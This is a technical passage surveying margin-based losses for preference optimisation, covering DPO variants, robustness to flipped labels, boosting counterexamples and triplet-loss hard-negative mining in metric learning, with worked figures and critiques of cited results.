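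Mohri and Zhong compare a model with the best one in its own family and reach a very different conclusion, that a target margin is necessary. Their argument depends on an unusual definition of equicontinuity, which requires that for every ε above zero, some prompt has two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the family. This is much weaker than the ordinary definition, which requires that a small change of input produce a small change of output, with one bound that holds for every function in the family. They also assume that for any pair of responses some model gets the order right, and that the family includes a model that scores everything zero.

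In Mohri and Zhong's one-pair proof, suppose the scores of the only pair in the data can differ by at most 0.01. The best achievable logistic loss is then log(1 + exp(−0.01)) = 0.688. The all-zero model has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 worse, but it ties the two responses. Their convention counts a tie as an error, so this model's error rate is 100%, while the best model's is zero. A model that reverses the order by 0.01 also has a small excess loss and a 100% error rate, without a tie. Since the limit on the score difference can be as small as we like, no formula can convert a small excess loss into a small excess error for every data distribution. The same argument works for any continuous surrogate that never rises as the margin grows.

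The example doesn't support the abstract's claim that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error high, because the loss in the example can't go below 0.688. Each misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so a model with an average logistic loss of 0.07 can misrank at most about 10% of the pairs it was measured on.

The theorem's assumptions also fit badly with Mohri and Zhong's claim that training can scale up a language model's scores without limit. If one model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 0.01, and the family includes its rescaled versions, another model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 100. No pair then has a small maximum gap, so the theorem doesn't apply.

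Their remedy is to replace the loss Φ(u) with Φ(u − γ), where γ is a target margin. Every misranked pair then costs at least Φ(−γ), which leads to a bound of the form

excess error ≤ (excess shifted loss)/Φ(−γ) + A,

leaving out terms that are zero for a single pair. The extra term A is the price of asking for a margin that the models may be unable to provide. If the best possible ranking has no errors but no model can separate responses by more than K, and γ is greater than K, then A is at least Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ). For the hinge loss raised to the power k, this ratio is

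(1 − K/(1 + γ))^k.

The table gives its value for γ = 2.

| Largest possible gap K | Hinge (k = 1) | Squared hinge (k = 2) | Cubic hinge (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With K = 1 and γ = 2, even if a model ranks every pair correctly, the bound on its error rate is at least 67% under the hinge and 30% under the cubic hinge. Mohri and Zhong prefer steep losses because of this difference. It is a difference in what their proof can guarantee, and the actual error rate could be zero in all of these cases. They also write that the cubic hinge's ratio (the 30% above) decays to zero for large margins, but under their formula it increases with γ when K is fixed. At K = 1, raising γ from 2 to 9 raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.73.

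Only the first row matters for the claim of necessity, because the negative theorem relies on pairs with a tiny K. In that row, the extra term is close to 1 for all three losses, so the bound allows an error rate of about 99% even for a model with the lowest achievable loss. The counterexample also holds with the logistic loss. When γ = 1 and K = 0.01, the all-zero model's loss is 1.313 and the best model's is 1.306, so a model with a 100% error rate is again almost optimal. Shrinking the target for similar responses doesn't help either, because the extra term is still 0.993 with a target of 0.01 for this pair.

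Mohri and Zhong get a useful guarantee if every model in the family separates every pair of responses by at least γ. This assumption rules out pairs that a model scores less than γ apart, which are the ones that cause trouble. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that a continuous network can satisfy the assumption only if its preference between two responses never changes with the prompt.

The ordinary DPO loss, without a target, is also provably consistent when the data are finite, the labels are certain and free of contradictions, and some model separates the data and can scale up its scores. A target margin is therefore unnecessary for consistency under these conditions, and it isn't enough to guarantee consistency in the case that motivated it. Finding out whether it helps in ordinary training requires experiments.

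### Structure-aware DPO in experiments

Mohri and Zhong's SA-DPO is a variant of DPO that sets larger target margins for responses that differ more in meaning. They measure this difference by comparing the responses' embeddings from a separate text-embedding model.

Their main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled preferences. They froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, a method called LoRA. They chose SimPO's fixed target of 0.7 by searching on held-out data and scaled SA-DPO's targets to average 0.7 as well. The table gives ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

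| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Hard subset (most similar 20%) | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

SA-DPO's 11-point gain over DPO on the hard subset is much larger than the other gains and is hard to reconcile with the row above. The hard subset should make up at least a fifth of the more similar half. An 11-point gain there would by itself raise that half's accuracy by at least 2.2 points, but it rose by only 1.8. By these averages, SA-DPO did slightly worse than DPO on the rest of the half.

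On a second data set, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SA-DPO led DPO by about 2 points on both halves. Mohri and Zhong then used an automatic judge, PairRM, to compare the Qwen models' responses to 200 prompts, and SA-DPO won 58.5% of the time against DPO (95% confidence interval about 52% to 65%). They didn't test DPO with a constant target of 0.7, and SimPO also differs from SA-DPO in having no reference policy. The results therefore favour SA-DPO as a whole but don't show how much of the gain comes from varying the target.

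Mohri and Zhong argue that SA-DPO keeps a model from learning spurious differences between synonyms, but a smaller experiment with 100 nearly identical pairs casts doubt on this explanation. SA-DPO ended with an average implicit reward margin of about 6.3 on these pairs, against 1.7 for DPO, so it separated them more. Both margins are also far larger than the tiny K in the negative theorem.

Mohri and Zhong compared loss shapes on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a target margin of 1. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. They do not say that these pairs were held out. The 99.7% was probably measured on the training pairs, because the experiment was about how quickly each loss converges, and human preferences in this data are too inconsistent for a model to predict 99.7% of new labels. If so, the result shows that the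 cubic hinge fits its training labels very well, including any wrong ones.

### How well do trained models rank new pairs?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities that leading preference-trained models gave to the two responses in each pair, and found that most models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference data sets. Wills and colleagues instead rank pairs by implicit reward, and caution that high accuracy doesn't show that the policy writes better responses. Both responses in a pair can become less probable while the ranking improves.

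The same pairs and loss can train an explicit reward model, which differs from an implicit one only in how it computes the score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on new pairs from the training source, pairs with similar content in different words, and pairs from other domains. The margin in the table is the average absolute difference between the two responses' rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards.

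| Training data | Test pairs | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
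| RewardMATH | Other maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Earlier work had found that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones, especially on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues found that this holds when the wording changes, but that after training on chat, implicit models did better than explicit ones on maths and code.

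One suspected cause was that an implicit reward model must also be able to generate good answers, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a graph puzzle in which the task is to find a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model, but couldn't generate any valid routes.

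They trace the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on individual tokens. In the earlier example, where only the model's last layer is trained and each response is one token, that layer has a separate list of weights for each token. Training on a pair of responses changes only the lists for those two tokens. If neither token of a test pair appeared in training, the gap between their implicit rewards stays at zero and the accuracy at 50%. An explicit reward model instead applies one list of weights to the network's internal representation of every response. If that representation places similar meanings close together, what the model learns about one phrase carries over to others with a similar meaning.

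The older margin theory applies most directly to an explicit reward model with fixed representations and separable training pairs. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that the model's weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin separator. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. Im and Li's positive result for DPO is compatible with the failure of implicit models, because their test pairs combine new prompts with responses from training.

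With longer responses, an implicit model's accuracy can fall below chance. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four phrases of agreement over four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked all of the paraphrases correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of others that fit the same context, including its paraphrases.

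The margins in the table are a poor guide to which model is more accurate. Explicit models had wider margins in every row, including the one where their accuracy was ten points lower. After training on RewardMATH, their average margin on chat and code was still about three quarters of a standard deviation, even though their accuracy was 50.5%.

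## How do margin losses respond to wrong labels?

Removing words from a spam email changes an input and leaves its label alone. Against small changes of this kind, the weight penalty of a support vector machine gives an exact form of protection. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who can move the training examples, as long as the distances add up to at most c. The designer wants the boundary with the lowest total hinge loss after the worst possible moves δᵢ:

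minimise over w and b the largest value of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) over all moves with Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

They prove that if no boundary separates the data, this problem is equivalent to

minimise c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − uᵢ).

Moving an example by some distance changes its margin by at most ‖w‖ times that distance, so a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget to move one misclassified example, because the hinge loss there rises steadily as the margin falls. For the spam filter with ‖w‖ = 5, a budget of 0.4 adds at most 2 to the loss. On separable data the adversary may not be able to reach this maximum, because it may use up part of the budget before any example's loss starts to rise.

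A wrong label is a much larger disturbance. In a linear reward model, swapping the two responses of a pair changes the difference vector d to −d, a distance of 2‖d‖. A small budget therefore covers a swap only when the two responses are nearly identical.

### Four examples that defeat the logistic loss

In 2000, Dietterich compared boosting with bagging, which trains each decision tree on a random resample of the data and gives each tree an equal vote. Boosting was more accurate when the labels were mostly right, but bagging did much better when many were wrong. The usual explanation is that AdaBoost's exponential loss puts very heavy weight on mislabelled examples. Other researchers therefore built boosting algorithms on losses with gentler slopes, such as the logistic loss.

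Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that gentler slopes are not enough to protect against wrong labels. Their proof uses four examples, all labelled +1, and a linear classifier with two weights and no offset. Preference pairs fit this setup well because the offset cancels and every difference "chosen minus rejected" has the label +1. The positions of the examples depend on a small number γ, which is 0.02 in the table. The last two columns give the scores under two classifiers.

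| Example | Position | Copies | Score, w = (50, 0) | Score, w = (2.45, 9.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 1 | 50 | 2.45 |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Penaliser | (γ, −γ) | 2 | 1 | −0.14 |

Any classifier that uses only the first feature, with a positive weight, gets all four examples right. Training with the logistic loss also finds a correct classifier when none of the labels are wrong.

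Suppose each label is flipped with a probability of 10%. Under w = (50, 0), flipping the large-margin example's label to −1 gives it a logistic loss of about 50, and the average loss of this correct classifier is 1.56. To reduce the loss, training has to keep the first weight near 2.5, but the other examples then get a margin of only about 0.05 from the first feature. Raising the second weight reduces the loss further, because each unit adds 5γ to the puller's margin and takes γ from each of the two penalisers, a net gain of 3γ. The lowest possible loss, 0.56, is at w = (2.45, 9.27), which misclassifies both penalisers and so gets half the examples wrong, no better than random guessing.

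The theorem covers every loss that is convex, never rises as the margin grows, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and tends to zero for large margins. The logistic loss, the exponential loss, the squared hinge and the cubic hinge qualify. These conditions exclude the ordinary hinge, which has a corner, and the squared loss, which rises again past its target. For any qualifying loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, some γ makes the best classifier fail.

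Each loss misclassifies the penalisers when γ is below a threshold, and this threshold varies greatly between losses. The values below come from solving for the best weights on these four examples. A loss with a higher threshold fails more easily.

| Loss | 1% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| Logistic | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| Squared hinge | 0.023 | 0.083 |
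| Cubic hinge | 0.033 | 0.072 |
| Exponential | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Squared | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The hinge loss also fails, although the theorem does not cover it. At γ = 0.02 with 1% of the labels flipped, the hinge and logistic losses still classify everything correctly, but the losses with steeper tails do not. The squared loss fails when γ is below 0.083 even with clean labels, so flipping labels makes it no worse.

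Long and Servedio also show that two standard safeguards for boosting can fail. Stopping early doesn't help on a suitably rotated copy of the data, because a boosting algorithm changes one weight at a time and its first step already produces the bad classifier. A fixed cap on the sum of the absolute weights fails on another small data set.

To check that the problem isn't limited to two features, Long and Servedio generated data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 yes-or-no features. A quarter of the examples were large-margin examples, a quarter were pullers and half were penalisers. A simple majority vote of the features classified every example correctly. Long and Servedio then flipped 10% of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for misclassified examples.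 *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) argues that LogitBoost fails on a similar problem because mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers each push with nearly the maximum strength, while each penaliser pushes only weakly.

### A richer model or a different loss

The four examples cause trouble because a linear model can't give all of them the scores that minimize the loss. With 10% flips, the logistic loss is lowest when every example has a score of log 9, or about 2.2. No pair of weights achieves this, but a decision tree easily could. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, built a boosting algorithm that can train either linear models or trees with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, the linear version could fail after a single step, while the tree version learned the right classifier at any flip rate below one half. They conclude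 that the linear model is mainly responsible for the failure and that convex losses have been unfairly blamed.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, had proved a general version. If the model can be any function at all, random flips don't change which class the best model predicts, for any loss that meets the classical consistency condition from the first section. The cost is that richer models need more data.

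Another option is to keep the model and change the loss. Suppose the loss φ satisfies

φ(u) + φ(−u) = K

for some constant K and every margin u. If a share e of the labels is flipped, the average loss of an example is

(1 − e)φ(u) + eφ(−u) = (1 − 2e)φ(u) + eK.

This is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same model minimises both, even when the family of models is limited. The ramp loss, a hinge capped at 2, satisfies the condition. An example with a margin of −4 has a loss of 2, the same as one with a margin of −1, and its gradient is zero. On the four examples, the best classifier under the ramp loss is correct for every γ.

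The ramp loss isn't convex, and gradient descent can get stuck because badly misclassified examples contribute no gradient, even when their labels are right. BrownBoost applies a similar remedy to boosting by no longer trying to fit examples that it has misclassified for long enough. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost tolerated random label flips, and describes a method for choosing its extra parameters. Non-convex losses can still fail, though. When van Rooyen and colleagues tested another one, the t-logistic loss, on samples from Long and Servedio's problem, it made no errors with 20% of labels flipped but had an average error of 22% with 30% flipped.

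The same paper shows that the only convex loss that satisfies the condition, apart from scaling and shifting, is the unhinged loss, 1 − u. This is the hinge without the floor at zero, so every example has equal influence on the weights, whatever its margin. The loss has no minimum unless something limits the length of the weights. With such a limit, the solution points along the average of yᵢxᵢ, and random flips shrink this average by a factor of 1 − 2e without changing its direction. A support vector machine with a strong enough weight penalty gives the same solution, because no example reaches the target margin, where the floor begins. In samples of 800 examples from Long and Servedio's problem, the unhinged loss made no errors even with 40% of the labels flipped. The hinge, with almost no weight penalty, had an average error of 15% with 10% of the labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped.

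Immunity to flips does not guarantee accuracy, however. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with a separable data set on which the unhinged loss misclassifies half the data even with clean labels. All the labels are again +1. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). For γ = 0.05, the weights point along (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a negative score. The unhinged loss rewards widening the margin on a correct example as much as improving the score of a wrong one, so the two easy groups outweigh the difficult one. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss often does reasonably well on natural data, but van Rooyen and colleagues' own tests include a data set where its error was 19% with clean labels, against 5% for the hinge. The hinge's error passed 19% only when they flipped a fifth of the labels.

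### What random flips do to preferences

If a share p of people prefers response A to response B, and each label is flipped with probability e, the observed share is

(1 − 2e)p + e.

For e below one half, the observed preference rate is above 50% exactly when p is, so the flips make preferences look weaker but do not reverse them. With e = 0.2, a 75% preference looks like 65%, and a 99% preference looks like 79%. The leads that minimise the logistic loss shrink from 1.10 and 4.60 to 0.62 and 1.35, so the lead shrinks most for strong preferences. A unanimous preference now has a finite optimal lead of 1.39 instead of the infinite one in the previous section, if there are enough labels to average over.

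A large network with unlimited data would therefore still learn the right order. In practice, wrong labels can do harm in three ways.

Long and Servedio's example relies on a limited family of models. Reward models are also limited, because they give each response a single score. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with log odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the log odds are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. No three scores fit these, because the first two would require log odds of 1.14 for A over C. The error is small here, but a reward model can't fit the flipped data exactly even though the original choices followed Bradley-Terry perfectly.

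Wrong labels also matter when data is limited. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e but leaves the random variation about as large. Keeping the same accuracy then takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

The last is that flips may not be random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula for flip rates that differ by direction. If labels in favour of A flip with probability e₀ and labels in favour of B with probability e₁, the observed share is

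(1 − e₀)p + e₁(1 − p).

Suppose A is the shorter response and annotators in a hurry tend to pick the longer one, so that e₀ = 0.4 and e₁ = 0.05. If 70% of people would prefer A on reflection, A wins only 43.5% of the labels. The labels therefore favor the wrong response even though both flip rates are below one half, and more data of the same kind would only make that result more certain.

### How many labels are wrong?

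Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and annotators disagreed only because of independent mistakes, about 16% of labels would be wrong. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite an estimate of 25–30% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a range of 5–20% for most real annotation.

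None of these figures separates mistakes from differences of taste. Two careful people can disagree about which of two poems is better without either label being wrong. The logistic loss handles such disagreement correctly by giving the preferred poem a smaller lead. Correcting the disagreement as if it were noise would exaggerate how much people agree.

### Early training tolerates random flips

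Im and Li extend their analysis of short training runs to flipped labels. The prompts again form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. Let k measure how tightly each cluster is concentrated, d the number of dimensions and N the number of training examples. If the two clusters point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the error rate on new clean pairs is at most a constant times

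exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k))),

as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a gap of order ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N/N). The flip rate appears only in this condition and not in the bound. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential factor is 0.02 at k = 0.1 and below one in a million at k = 0.2. Im and Li therefore predict that accuracy on tight, well-separated clusters stays nearly flat as flips increase and collapses only close to 50%. With loose or overlapping clusters, accuracy should start to fall much sooner.

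They tested this by training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject a given attitude. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of five points, and trained with the logistic loss of DPO, the squared loss of IPO and a hinge loss in the style of SLiC, averaging ten runs each. In the model's representations, the centres of the two clusters of statements are 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first attitude and approached a straight-line decline sooner on the second. The pattern was similar for all three losses. Across models, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the widest separation and was the most robust to flips, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the narrowest separation and was the least robust.

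It makes sense that the shape of the loss matters so little in short training. When a policy starts as a copy of its reference, every pair has a margin of zero, so any of these losses gives all pairs equal weight in the gradient. Early training is therefore close to training with the unhinged loss, whose gradient direction random label flips can't change. On Long and Servedio's four examples, gradient descent with small steps first moves the weights along (1.06, 0.06), which classifies all four correctly, and the second weight overtakes the first only later. Their result on early stopping doesn't contradict this, because it concerns boosting, which changes the weight of one feature at a time.

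However, two-cluster data with one pair of answers is about the easiest case. Open-ended chat has few tight clusters, and the flip rate has a clear effect there.

### Correcting the loss

If the designer knows the flip rate, a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues shows how to undo its effect on average. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury and colleagues applied the correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO, or rDPO. If ℓ(u) is the usual logistic loss, the corrected loss is

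((1 − e)ℓ(u) − eℓ(−u)) / (1 − 2e).

An older heuristic, conservative DPO or cDPO, mixes in the reversed label with a plus sign:

(1 − e)ℓ(u) + eℓ(−u).

Since ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, the rDPO loss equals ℓ(u) − u · e/(1 − 2e), and the cDPO loss equals ℓ(u) + e · u. At e = 0.2, rDPO adds 0.33 to the upward push on every pair's margin, while cDPO subtracts 0.2 from it. As a result, cDPO pushes margins above 1.39 back down. For pairs with a single label, rDPO pushes margins to grow without limit even more strongly than DPO does. In effect, rDPO is DPO plus a multiple of the unhinged loss. Its correction is right on average over many labels, but it treats every individual pair as correctly labelled. It also becomes unstable as e approaches one half, because the denominator 1 − 2e approaches zero.

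*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO won clearly more often than DPO and cDPO in two experiments, one of which trained Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4 as the judge. In a larger comparison two years later, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three runs.

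| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO loses about 15 points when 30% of the labels are flipped. rDPO recovers roughly a third of that, and cDPO does worse than ordinary DPO. After only one pass through the data, the methods other than PLC-DPO and RW-DPO were within about a point of each other. The formulas suggest that this is because, near a margin of zero, rDPO and cDPO only multiply every example's gradient by the same constant, which optimisers such as Adam largely cancel.

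The methods in the last two rows try to judge each pair separately. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, gives every pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

w · P(label) + (1 − w) · P(opposite label),

where P comes from the policy's implicit rewards. A pair with w = 1 trains as in DPO, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 trains with its label reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label clearly enough. PLC-DPO instead mixes the original and the reversed label for every pair, using a fixed formula.

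Both methods hold steady as more labels are flipped, but finding the flipped pairs can't fully explain this. At the three flip rates, 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, exactly the shares expected if the correction were spread at random. RW-DPO put more of its correction on flipped pairs, 26–51%, but won no more often than PLC-DPO. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. Errors in UltraFeedback's own labels could explain part of this advantage, but the methods may also help for a reason unrelated to wrong labels, such as restraining the largest updates.

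There is a limit to how well any method can find flips from one label per pair. Suppose a method knows the true preferences exactly, and a pair is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues show that its chance of misjudging the pair is still

1/(1 + exp(|u|)),

where u is the true difference in reward. This is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at 3, because a label that goes against the majority may be an honest minority choice. To find every flip among 20,000 pairs, all the differences would have to be about 10 or more.

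In simulations with a linear reward model, knowing the flip rate helped restore the strength of preferences much more than their order. The direction of the learned weights determines how the model ranks responses, and their length determines how strong its preferences are. Averaged over flip rates of 10–40%, random flips raised the error in direction from 0.15 to 0.38. rDPO left this error at 0.38 and improved only the length. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error in direction was 0.59 for both DPO and rDPO, and RW-DPO lowered it only to 0.57.

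### Heavy tails or protection from swapped pairs?

Mohri and Zhong recommend losses whose penalty grows steeply for misranked pairs, because these losses do better on their ratio for models with a limited range of scores. Research on label noise suggests the opposite. When a pair's label is swapped and its margin is −4, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 75 under the cubic hinge loss and about 1 under the logistic loss.

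Mohri and Zhong discuss the opposite choice too. Generalized cross-entropy, a bounded loss that is popular for noisy classification, has the form

(1 − P^q)/q,

where P = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the probability that the model gives to the label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes the logistic loss, and at q = 1 it satisfies the condition φ(u) + φ(−u) = K. The setting therefore controls how much a badly misranked pair counts. The table compares its push at u = −4 with that of a borderline pair at u = 0.2.

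| Loss | Push at −4 relative to push at 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Cubic hinge | 39 |
| Logistic | 2.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 1 | 0.07 |

Mohri and Zhong object to bounded losses because the losses' ratio tends to 1 as the target margin grows, which makes the guarantee uninformative. This is a weakness of the bound, and the guarantee for steep losses does not depend on whether the labels are right.

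The paper's own experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data suggests that the steep tail leads a model to learn wrong labels. The cubic hinge fitted 99.7% of what were probably its training pairs, so if 25–30% of those labels are wrong, it learned nearly all of the wrong ones. DPO fitted 71.6%, close to the 70–75% expected of a model that ranks every pair correctly despite the wrong labels. The match may be a coincidence, since DPO surely misranks some correctly labelled pairs.

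Which advice is better depends on why a pair is badly misranked. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and 20% of labels are flipped at random. If the model contradicts a label by a margin of 4, there is a 93% chance that the label was flipped. Even with 5% flips the chance is 74%, and most of the remaining pairs are correctly recorded minority choices, which shouldn't outweigh the majority either. A steep loss puts most of its weight on these pairs. But if the model is wrong about a whole class of responses, the badly misranked pairs are the ones that could correct it, and a bounded loss gives them almost no weight.

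The conflict is mild at the start of DPO training, when every margin is zero, and grows as the margins spread out. In methods that score responses without a reference, such as SLiC-HF and SimPO, it is present from the first step because pairs start with very different margins. By the end of training, a policy should be better at recognising wrong labels. RW-DPO's flags became more precise in the second pass through the data, but at most half of the flagged pairs had been flipped, so discarding them all would have removed at least as many unflipped labels as flipped ones.

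## What happened when metric learning trained on the hardest examples?

Whether badly misranked examples help or harm training also became a question in metric learning, when researchers began to pick training examples for their difficulty. Metric learning trains a model to measure distance so that similar items lie close together and dissimilar items lie farther apart. Which items count as similar depends on the task. For example, Weinberger and Saul (2009) explain in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* that sorting photos of faces by age calls for a different distance than sorting them by gender, even if both start from the same measurements.

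### From nearest neighbours to triplets

Weinberger and Saul's method, large margin nearest neighbour, improves a classifier that gives a new item the most common label among the k training items closest to it. It multiplies every input by a matrix L, which it learns from the training data. Write D² for the squared distance between two items after this multiplication. Before training, the method picks k target neighbours for each item, usually the k closest items with the same label. The loss is

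(1 − µ) · Σ D²(item, target neighbour) + µ · Σ max(0, 1 + D²(item, target neighbour) − D²(item, item of another class)),

where µ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first sum pulls target neighbours closer. The second is a hinge loss with a target margin of 1, and it pushes away items of other classes that come too close. Like the support vector machine's weight penalty, the first sum also makes it costly to meet the target margin just by enlarging L. Most items of other classes are far away and add nothing to the loss, so Weinberger and Saul could save time by checking only a fraction of the constraints. An earlier version of the method, by Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul (2005), had a test error of 1.3% on handwritten digits.

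The method lets one class form several clusters. In an artificial example, two groups of points lie far apart, and within each group two classes alternate in narrow stripes. Plain distances give an error of 6.9%, and the learned distance lowers it to 3.7%. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method designed to draw each whole class together, gives an error of 49%, about the same as guessing.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, replaced the matrix with a deep network for recognising faces. The network turns a photo into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers scaled to length 1. Each training example is a triplet made up of an anchor photo, a positive (another photo of the same person) and a negative (a photo of someone else). The triplet loss is

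max(0, D²(anchor, positive) − D²(anchor, negative) + α), with α = 0.2.

This is a hinge loss whose margin is the negative's squared distance from the anchor minus the positive's. The table gives the loss for three possible negatives when the positive's squared distance is 0.5.

| Negative | Squared distance from anchor | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
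| Hard | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

### Why training needs a selection rule

A data set with ten photos of each of 1,000 people contains about 900 million triplets. Doubling the photos per person would give more than eight times as many, because the number of triplets grows roughly with the cube of the number of photos per person.

Most of these triplets soon have zero loss. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, point out that random points on a sphere in 128 dimensions are nearly all about 1.41 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.06. In the example above, a negative affects training only if it is less than 0.84 from the anchor, so a randomly chosen negative would almost never affect it.

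Schroff and colleagues found that training on the hardest negative, the photo of another person that lies closest to the anchor, could make the network collapse early in training and map every photo to the same point. They instead used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the target margin. To find enough of them, they trained on batches of about 1,800 photos, with around 40 of each person sampled. Their system reached 99.63% accuracy on a standard test of whether two photos show the same person.

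When training uses only hard negatives, collapse lowers the loss. If every photo has the same embedding, all distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, so its triplet has a loss above 0.2. Triplets with semi-hard negatives have a loss below 0.2, so collapse would raise it.

The semi-hard rule has a drawback too, because fewer negatives fall inside the narrow band as training goes on. Wu and colleagues argue that progress eventually stops for lack of examples. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (Song, Jegelka and colleagues, 2016) describes a common version of the rule that picks the farthest negative available when none in the batch is farther away than the positive.

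### How hard negatives cause collapse

The hinge loss has the same slope for every triplet that violates the margin, but the force on an embedding also depends on distance, because the gradient of a squared distance has a magnitude of twice the distance. A positive at distance 1 therefore pulls on the anchor with strength 2, while a negative at distance 0.1 pushes with strength 0.2. Wu and colleagues explain that these strong pulls and weak pushes draw all the points together. Using the plain distance instead of its square gives both forces strength 1.

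The direction of the push can still be wrong, because it follows the line between the anchor and the negative, and the estimates of their positions are noisy. If the two are 1 apart and noise shifts one of them sideways by 0.1, the direction changes by about 6 degrees. If they are only 0.05 apart, the same shift changes it by about 63 degrees. The hardest negatives always lie close enough to the anchor for noise to cause such large errors.

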